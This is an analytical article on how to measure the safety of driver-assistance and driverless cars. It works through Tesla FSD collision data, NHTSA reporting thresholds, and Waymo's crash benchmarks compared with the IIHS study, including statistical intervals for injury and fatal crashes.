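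Vehicle age also affects the comparison. Reuters gives an average age of 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have safety features that older ones lack. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points to evidence that age is not the only difference. Tesla reports 776,000 miles per major collision off the highway for its pre-2014 cars and 505,000 for the average US vehicle. Both groups are old and have human drivers, so the gap must come from something else, such as who the drivers are, where they drive or how Tesla counts crashes.

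### The comparison within Tesla's fleet

Tesla argues that the fairest comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and its own cars driven manually, since the same sensors record both. This removes the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes and most of the difference in age. The European dashboard also breaks the North American figures down by road, with collisions from January to October 2025:

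| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

With all roads combined, FSD has 61% fewer major collisions per mile than the manual cars in this table, which have active safety features. But owners use FSD mostly on highways, where collisions are rarest even in manual driving. If the manual cars had driven as many miles as FSD on the same mix of roads, they would have had about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, or 49% fewer. The different mix of roads explains part of FSD's advantage, but FSD still has the lower rate on every class of road.

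Tesla acknowledges that the data don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. Easier conditions could explain the remaining 49% only if the miles on which owners choose FSD were about half as risky as the manual miles on the same class of road. Koopman suspects a bias in FSD's favor. He cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which would leave a human to drive some of the most dangerous miles. He also suggests that owners who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in areas with better roads.

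Koopman also objects to the five-second rule. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds, and a driver who takes over from a confused system might crash ten seconds later. But the rule alone is unlikely to explain the difference between FSD's rate and the manual rate on the same roads. For the two rates to match, the rule would have to exclude about 370 major collisions, nearly as many as it counts.

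Koopman also warns that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Tesla says it doesn't publish a death rate for FSD because its automatic reports don't record whether anyone died. Tesla has more than enough miles to calculate one. At the 2024 American rate, human drivers would average about 52 deaths over 4.4 billion miles, so a complete count of deaths could be enough to detect a rate half as high.

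Koopman concludes that Tesla's report supports "nothing useful" about FSD's safety in practice. He wrote that before Tesla published the breakdown by road, and it now seems too harsh, because the data support the modest claim that Tesla owners have fewer recorded airbag crashes per mile when they use FSD. The data don't show how much of the difference FSD causes. In July 2026, Tesla claimed a larger advantage in Europe, 5.2-fold over manual driving with active safety features. That figure covers five countries and less than four months, and zecar advises caution until someone outside Tesla verifies it.

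Even a perfectly controlled comparison of this kind would measure supervised driving. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for FSD's low collision rates, and warns against judging safety by the software's manoeuvres alone. That is a fair defence of a driver-assistance product, but it means the collision record can't show that the cars would be safe without the driver.

### Kinds of events

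Each threshold for counting events has drawbacks. Physical contact of any kind is the most frequent event, so a fleet needs the fewest miles to measure it, but most contacts do little harm and human drivers often leave no record of theirs. Police-reportable crashes are recorded for human drivers too, but reporting rules vary by state and people don't always follow them. Crashes with any injury are closer to what matters, but the category includes everything from a sore neck to a death. Airbag deployment takes little judgement to identify, but the force that triggers it varies between cars. Serious injury or worse is the most important outcome to prevent, but it takes the most miles to measure.

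A company can also restrict its count to crashes that it considers its own fault. Koopman cites a claim that users of Super Cruise, General Motors' driver-assistance system, had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. They may still have had other crashes, and comparing the claim with a human rate would require assigning blame for human crashes by the same standard. Tesla's European dashboard similarly reports more than 793,000 test miles with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance", so there may have been collisions with other causes. The distance is also short enough that, at the North American rate for manually driven Teslas, there would be a 67% chance of no major collision.

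### The federal crash-reporting order

The main public source of crash reports on automated vehicles in the United States is an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the reporting thresholds, effective June 16, 2025. The order applies to named companies and to crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

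| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 systems | Level 3 to 5 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | No report | Monthly report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less only | No report | Monthly report if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

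The reports therefore no longer include light bumps from other cars to stationary driverless taxis. Before the amendment, according to NHTSA, companies also had to report tow-away crashes for level 2 systems. A fall in reports after June 2025 may thus reflect the new thresholds, and the counts for level 2 and driverless systems are not comparable.

Companies don't have to report how many miles they drove, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. A company with 20 reported crashes could be safer than one with 5 if it drove ten times as far. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage to the reports. It said the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that investigators can ask a company for its mileage when they need it.

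Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected in a letter released in June by Senator Markey's office (2026), and asked NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. They also complained that Tesla regularly redacts details of its FSD crashes as confidential business information. The order allows this for the written description of a crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operating domain. NHTSA's position is reasonable for a tool that finds defects, but it means outsiders must rely on whatever mileage each company chooses to publish.

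### Crashes that police never record

Human crash rates usually come from police reports, and many crashes never reach the police. Tesla cites NHTSA estimates, from a 2023 report by Blincoe and colleagues, that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. To correct for this:

estimated crashes = reported crashes / (1 − share unreported)

The correction for unreported crashes multiplies property-damage crashes by 2.5 and injury crashes by about 1.5. It raises NHTSA's 2024 total from 6.2 million crashes to about 13.7 million, and the rate from 188 to about 414 per 100 million miles. Automated cars log impacts that a human driver might not report to police, so comparing all of a fleet's contacts with police-reported human crashes makes the fleet look worse than it is.

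The national rate also needs a correction for the number of vehicles in each crash. It divides crashes by miles, so a crash counts once even if it involves two or more vehicles, as many do. A fleet's record, however, includes every crash that any of its vehicles is in. Multiplying the national rate by the average number of vehicles per crash, about 1.8, gives the rate at which an average vehicle is in a crash.

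Both corrections matter for Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It calculated that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers using Tesla's own figure of a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and about eight times as often using a rate of one crash every 500,000 miles, based on NHTSA data.

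The robotaxi count includes scrapes that would meet neither threshold for human crashes, so the mismatch here makes Tesla look worse. At the 2024 police-reported rate, with 1.8 vehicles per crash, an average vehicle would be in 2.7 crashes over 800,000 miles. Adding unreported crashes raises this to about 6. The robotaxis' 14 crashes would then be 2.3 times the average, though the benchmark should probably be higher still because they drive in cities. If 6 crashes were expected, the chance of 14 or more would be only 0.4%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. However, this result depends on a mileage estimate and on rough national corrections.

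Not all of these miles were driverless. Tesla launched the service with safety monitors in the front passenger seats and others watching remotely, and Reuters found that some cars still had a monitor aboard in 2026. Reuters also reported that the Austin fleet had only about 50 cars nearly a year after the launch. In April 2026, Tesla said it was extending the service to Dallas and Houston.

### One fleet at several thresholds

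Suppose a fleet's vehicles drive 10 million driverless miles and are in 90 crashes of any kind. Police would normally record 25 of these, and 4 involve an injury. The table compares these counts with an average vehicle's, using the 2024 national figures and 1.8 vehicles per crash.

| Fleet events counted | Human events counted | Fleet | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | Police-reported crashes | 90 | 34 | 166% more |
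| All crashes | All crashes, including unreported | 90 | 75 | 21% more |
| Police-reportable crashes | Police-reported crashes | 25 | 34 | 26% fewer |
| Injury crashes | Police-reported injury crashes | 4 | 9.3 | 57% fewer |
| Injury crashes | Injury crashes, including unreported | 4 | 13.7 | 71% fewer |

With matched thresholds for counting crashes, this fleet has somewhat more crashes of all kinds than human drivers but far fewer with injuries. A cautious car that other drivers often bump at low speed could produce both results. The company could say that the fleet has 71% fewer injury crashes, and a critic could say that it crashes more than twice as often as human drivers, but the critic's figure comes from mismatched thresholds.

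The injury count is also so small that one more crash would change the result. A fleet only as safe as an average vehicle, by the police-reported benchmark of 9.3, would have a 4.6% chance of 4 or fewer injury crashes, just inside the usual 5% limit. The chance of 5 or fewer would be 9.9%, so with one more injury crash the company could no longer claim 95% confidence that its fleet is safer. As with the mileage, the company should choose its threshold before seeing all five rows.

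## Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and a list of its crashes, and no other robotaxi company releases enough mileage data for a similar study. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same places. Its published figures imply 183 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,024 for human drivers. The 183 is close to a simple count, but the 1,024 depends on several choices about which human driving to use for comparison.

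### Building the benchmark

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, in the counties where it operates. To make the comparison with a fleet fair, it also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

It then divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to correct for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It does not correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes this way, so those benchmarks are probably a little low.

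Crash rates also vary within a city, and a taxi fleet spends much of its time in busy districts. Waymo therefore divides the map into small cells and weights the human rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. In simplified form:

benchmark = sum over areas of (fleet's share of miles × human rate) / (1 − share unreported)

Suppose human drivers have 1 police-reported injury crash per million miles in a city's suburbs and 5 in its centre, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their city-wide average is 1.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, or 5.6 after the correction for unreported crashes. If the fleet has 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, that is 33% below the city average, 68% below the location-adjusted rate and 79% below the rate with both corrections.

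The location adjustment makes the larger difference here, and it depends on an estimate of how far people drive in each cell. If that estimate is too low for busy districts, the benchmark will be too high.

For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash reported to NHTSA with an alleged injury, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its car and crashes in which its car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either. This treats driverless cars and human drivers alike, but if driverless cars cause other road users to swerve and crash more often than human drivers do, the comparison would not show it.

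### Waymo's results since 2023

The early comparisons were based on very few crashes. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million driverless miles, or about three crashes in total. Later papers reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted claims that other people made against the vehicle's insurer rather than using police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results over 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population.

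*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Kusano's team, extended the police-record method to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo put the reduction in injury crashes at 79% in a statement in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Waymo has also published running totals online since September 2024 (Waymo, 2025). In January 2025 it added a file showing where in each city its cars drive, which it says lets others reproduce the location adjustment (Waymo, 2025). The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in the editions for December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. Each edition includes all the earlier miles, so the three figures are not independent.

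The table gives the June 2026 results for injury crashes. The crash counts are those implied by the published rates and percentages.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected human crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Benchmark rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
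| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes, so the overall figure of 82% depends heavily on whether the city's benchmark of 6.71 is right.

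### Putting an interval on the rate ratio

The rate ratio is the fleet's crash rate divided by the benchmark rate. Over the same miles, it equals observed crashes divided by expected crashes, so for all injury crashes it is 183 / 1,024 = 0.18.

To allow for chance, analysts find the lowest and highest true averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count, then divide each by the count expected for human drivers. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

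Serious-injury crashes make a good example because there are so few of them. In its data to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, or 47 fewer. If human drivers would have had E of these crashes and Waymo had k, then E − k = 47 and k / E = 0.06. The only whole number of crashes that fits both rounded figures is 3, with about 50 expected. The interval follows in three steps:

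- The upper limit is the average m at which 3 or fewer crashes would have a 2.5% chance. Solving exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025 gives m = 8.77.
- The lower limit is the average m at which 3 or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. Solving 1 − exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.025 gives m = 0.62.
- Dividing both limits by 50 gives rate ratios of 0.175 and 0.012, or between 82% and 99% fewer crashes.

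By June 2026, the expected number had risen to about 58. The published percentages imply that Waymo still had three such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. That is a 95% reduction, with an interval of 85% to 99%.

The count of three could still rise. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If three pending cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

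Waymo also reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in each of Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. With no crashes observed, the upper limit on the average number of crashes is 3.69 in each city. Over the same mileage, human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. The Los Angeles record therefore supports a reduction of at least 63%. The Austin record is slightly too small to show any reduction, and the Atlanta record is consistent with a crash rate nearly twice that of human drivers.

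For injury crashes of any severity, the interval is much narrower, at 79% to 85% fewer. This interval accounts only for chance variation. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%, which is outside the interval. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily calculate an interval for the national estimate.

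Chance variation in the human crash record hardly affects the comparison. Waymo tested this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% below the human rate. The confidence interval accounts for chance in both the Waymo and human crash counts. The reduction would still have been statistically significant if the human rate had come from only 10 million miles of driving. The interval barely changed once the human mileage passed 100 million, and the actual benchmark used 17.8 billion miles.

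### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's published mileage but selected the crashes and built the human benchmark themselves.

Waymo's main method adds unreported crashes to the human count, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the automated-vehicle data. They started with 1,692 crash records that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a human was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as contact with a parking gate. After they also dropped two incidents with incomplete descriptions,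 736 remained.

For each of these crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally did not. At least two researchers had to agree on a case, and if no two did, all three discussed it. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and kept both groups. Waymo cars without a human driver accounted for 64 of the 159.

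Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), which is the 68% reduction in the study's headline. Waymo had 14 injury crashes, 81% fewer per mile than human drivers (interval 68% to 89%). Another seven crashes had injuries that were unconfirmed or of unknown severity. If all seven counted as injury crashes and no uncertain human crashes did, the reduction would be 72%.

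The results by city follow, with intervals calculated by the same exact method as above and the human rate treated as known.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected human crashes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
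| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 274% more |

The Austin figure comes from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and the preprint rounds it to 3%. It is based on two crashes, which are almost no evidence about Austin.

The comparison depends heavily on which crashes a reasonable person would report. Companies reported 372 crashes of Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Counting all of them would make Waymo's rate about 83% higher than the human police-reported rate, while counting only those the researchers were sure about would make it 88% lower. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

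An error that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. Teoh and colleagues call their method conservative, partly because they found police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But they also found it in 16% of the much larger group they judged not reportable. Across all companies, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 judged reportable. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would change its crash rate from 68% to about 64% below that of human drivers.

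Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the crash descriptions. On a sample chosen to match the institute's, the model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 60%. Jang also found that the descriptions often leave out relevant facts. Among crashes where another field of the report named a police agency, the model classified 47% as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

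### The disagreement over San Francisco

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the institute found 35% fewer crashes there. Part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different kinds of crash. For injury crashes, the institute found a 76% reduction, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

Human crash records may also be less complete in the San Francisco area. Of the crashes that police recorded there, 53% involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting, $300 instead of $1,000, could explain part of that gap, but Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and its share was 43%. If police around San Francisco seldom record minor crashes, the human rate for all crashes is too low and the 35% understates Waymo's advantage.

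The rest of the gap comes from the human injury rate. Dividing the institute's rates by 0.68, as Waymo does, makes the two benchmarks comparable.

| Area | Institute's human injury rate per million miles | After correction for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

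Waymo's benchmark and the institute's corrected rate are close in Phoenix and Los Angeles, even though they cover different years and areas. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times the institute's corrected rate.

Teoh and colleagues give a likely reason. Their human data cover the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and the surrounding towns, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city during the study. Human drivers probably crash more often there, so the institute's rate is too low for a fair comparison. Even so, 6.71 may not be correct. Waymo's cars have only slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even though the benchmark suggests that San Francisco is more than three times as dangerous for human drivers. Waymo's cars may be especially good at avoiding the crashes that dense streets produce, or the benchmark may be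 too high.

Replacing Waymo's benchmarks with the institute's corrected rates in all four cities, while keeping Waymo's for Atlanta, reduces the expected number of injury crashes from 1,024 to 604. Waymo's 183 crashes would then be 70% fewer than expected. In San Francisco alone, they would be 64% fewer instead of 90%.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

An error in the overall benchmark would change the reduction for every type of crash similarly, but the reductions Waymo reports differ greatly between types. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

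The institute's data help explain the difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes zero. A car's software can do much more to keep it from hitting the vehicle ahead than to keep it from being hit from behind.

Jang used this asymmetry in a comparison that needs no mileage. In a rear-end crash between two vehicles, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. Driverless vehicles struck another vehicle only 0.12 times as often as they were struck, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The sample covers all companies that filed reports, but most of the crashes involved Waymo vehicles.

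The method assumes that other drivers hit driverless cars from behind as often as they hit other vehicles. If driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often, the ratio will make them look safer than they are. Waymo's figures suggest that they don't get hit more often per mile, but that conclusion depends on mileage and a benchmark. Jang's result covers only rear-end crashes, so it supports the claim that these cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead but doesn't establish their total crash rate.

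### Careful drivers and newer cars

Waymo defends including drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the benchmark. It says it is measuring its service's effect on current road safety, which requires comparing its cars with the people who actually drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate either to include or to exclude these drivers, but they add that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a driverless service safe.

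A stricter benchmark, such as the crash rate of sober drivers, is hard to calculate. Police records show how many crashes involved drunk drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, but it can't turn that model into a crash rate per mile.

A simple calculation shows how much careful driving could matter:

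rate ratio against careful drivers = rate ratio against all drivers / (careful drivers' rate / average rate)

Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.18 times the average for human drivers. If careful drivers have half the average rate, Waymo's rate is 0.36 times theirs, or 64% lower. Careful drivers would need a rate 82% below average to match Waymo.

Professional drivers are another natural benchmark for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber drivers and 14.1 for Waymo's driverless pilot. Waymo had driven only about a million miles, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was then Waymo's main rival, had about 59 crashes per million miles in its driverless pilot and 64 in its commercial service. Waymo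 says no public data now allow such a comparison across a wide range of crash types.

To account for vehicle age, the Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's reduction in bodily-injury claims was 90% relative to these newer cars, only slightly smaller than the 92% relative to the average driver. For property-damage claims, the reduction was 86% rather than 88%. The injury figures imply that drivers of newer cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims per mile than the average driver. Some of that difference may come from more careful drivers rather than better safety equipment.

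### Slow streets, night driving and freeways

In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with only 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore have driven on slower streets than the human drivers. Teoh and colleagues couldn't correct for this because neither group's mileage is broken down by speed limit.

Fast roads alone can't explain Waymo's lower crash rate, although the mix of slower streets could account for some of it. None of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, while about 20% of human crashes did. Removing those human crashes but keeping all the human miles lowers the human benchmark from 4.06 to 3.27 and Waymo's reduction from 68% to 61%. Keeping all the miles understates the human rate on slower roads, because some of those miles were driven on faster ones. Another 24% of human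 crashes had no recorded speed limit, and removing those too, as a worst case, would still leave a reduction of 44%.

Differences in time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo cites research showing that human crash rates are higher late at night, but it can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. If its cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low.

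The comparison does not cover freeways or snow. Waymo has begun driving on freeways but says it has too few miles there for a comparison, and both its benchmark and the institute's exclude freeways. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has a driver who could be hurt, but a robotaxi often drives empty between passengers. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car. Of these 31 crashes, 19% involved an injury or unknown severity, compared with 45% of the crashes with passengers aboard. If the figure had been 45% for empty cars too, Waymo would have had about 39% more injury crashes, and the 81% reduction the institute found would have been about 74%.

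Jang measured the same effect across companies by comparing the share of fairly severe crashes that hurt anyone. The share was 66% for human drivers, 28% for driverless vehicles, and 44% for driverless vehicles with passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless vehicles. This correction is only approximate because passenger trips may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

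Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars, including pedestrians and the occupants of other vehicles. An empty car does put fewer people at risk, which is a benefit even if it is unrelated to driving skill.

Teoh and colleagues point out that empty trips also add traffic. Crashes per mile don't capture this, but at 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

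### Company data

Waymo employees wrote or helped write most of these studies. The company replies that the main papers passed peer review, and that anyone can download its mileage data and match each crash to its federal report. Concealing a serious crash would also be risky, because NHTSA can investigate and penalise a company that fails to report one.

The institute's study is the most useful outside check, but it depends on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. The institute also has ties to the company. Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for this kind of research with several of Waymo's authors, and Waymo lists the institute among its research partners.

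Jang gives a reason for caution about crash descriptions written by companies. The reports also record which part of each vehicle was hit, and in 26 crashes this indicated that the automated vehicle struck the other. The language model, given only the descriptions, identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in just 7 of the 26. People may read the same text more critically, but the institute's judgements about which vehicle caused a crash have the same weakness. Its total crash rate depends less on how a company describes blame, and an airbag deployment counts regardless of the description.

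### Several corrections at once

None of these objections is large enough on its own to reverse Waymo's result, but more than one could be right. The table applies several of them cumulatively to the June 2026 injury figures. Halving the rate for careful drivers is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has measured it.

| Benchmark | Expected human crashes | Reduction with 183 Waymo crashes |
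|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 1,024 | 82% |
| Institute's human rates, corrected for unreported crashes | 604 | 70% |
| The same, for newer cars (20% lower) | 483 | 62% |
| The same, for careful drivers in newer cars (half as high again) | 242 | 24% |

Adjusting for empty cars as well would raise Waymo's count from 183 to about 254 and eliminate the advantage. This combination of adjustments is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because it uses a San Francisco rate that is probably too low for the city's dense streets and may count the same advantage twice if careful people tend to buy newer cars. Even so, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on the same kinds of streets, and no plausible error in the benchmark changes that. They probably also do better than a sober, attentive person in a new car, but this is unproven because it depends on how often such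 people crash.

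## What injury crashes can say about deaths

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo doesn't claim to know whether they also cause fewer deaths. The company says its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. Anyone making a claim about deaths has to rely on a handful of fatal crashes or infer it from more common events.

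### Fatal crashes involving driverless cars

By October 2026, three fatal crashes had involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel. One person died in each, and Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

| Date and place | What happened | Within the 271.3 million miles? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, San Francisco | A speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car. A passenger in another vehicle died. | Yes |
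| September 2025, Tempe, Arizona | A motorcycle ran into the back of a slowing Waymo car. A passing car then hit the rider. | Yes |
| August 2026, Dallas | A car hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo car going the other way. | No |

Waymo's federal filing on the San Francisco crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the Waymo car's speed as zero. According to Waymo's statement in Highways News' *San Francisco*, the speeding car hit another vehicle, which then hit the Waymo car from behind.

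In Tempe, the Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph. According to the filing, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, the car was preparing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, and another car hit the rider and left the scene.

Dallas police said the man was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the same order of impacts. This death falls outside Waymo's published mileage, which ends in June 2026 and doesn't include Dallas. Counting the death without the corresponding miles would overstate the fleet's death rate.

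A vehicle can be involved in a crash without being at fault. Under the federal reporting order, NHTSA treats a vehicle as involved if it hits another road user, or if its steering, braking or other behaviour allegedly contributed to someone else's crash. Comparisons with human drivers should normally use involvement, because human crash totals also include blameless drivers.

The list may grow. On November 16, 2026, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries and two others with less serious ones (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

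A list limited to driverless cars also leaves out deaths that occur while a human driver is supervising the system. In October 2026 a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph killed a 71-year-old man who had walked onto a freeway in Vallejo, California. Its driver told police that the car was driving itself, according to the L.A. Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). Police said their preliminary review of the video showed the car braking and swerving before it hit him.

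### Bounds on the death rate

At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.0 deaths. Two deaths occurred over that distance, a rate of 0.74, which is 32% lower. But a fleet with the national rate would have two or fewer deaths over the same distance 43% of the time.

The upper confidence bound depends heavily on each death:

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
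|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |

With two deaths, the data can't rule out a death rate twice the national average.

Kalra and Paddock's requirement rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to 578 million with two. Their calculation also uses a national benchmark, which mixes city streets with freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas. A benchmark for those areas could be quite different from the national one. Even between cities, Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. The company has also published human benchmarks for fatal crashes, but it doesn't yet report its own results against them.

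The national rate also needs adjusting for the number of vehicles in each crash, which is easier to do with fatal crashes than with deaths. There were 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2024. If we assume that the average fatal crash involves 1.5 vehicles, human drivers would be in about 4.5 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage:

expected fatal crashes = 1.10 × 1.5 × 2.713 = 4.5

Waymo's two fatal crashes are 55% fewer than the 4.5 expected at the human rate. But if Waymo's true rate were the same as that of human drivers, there would still be an 18% chance of seeing two or fewer. The upper bound on the rate ratio is 1.4, which would mean 40% more fatal crashes than human drivers.

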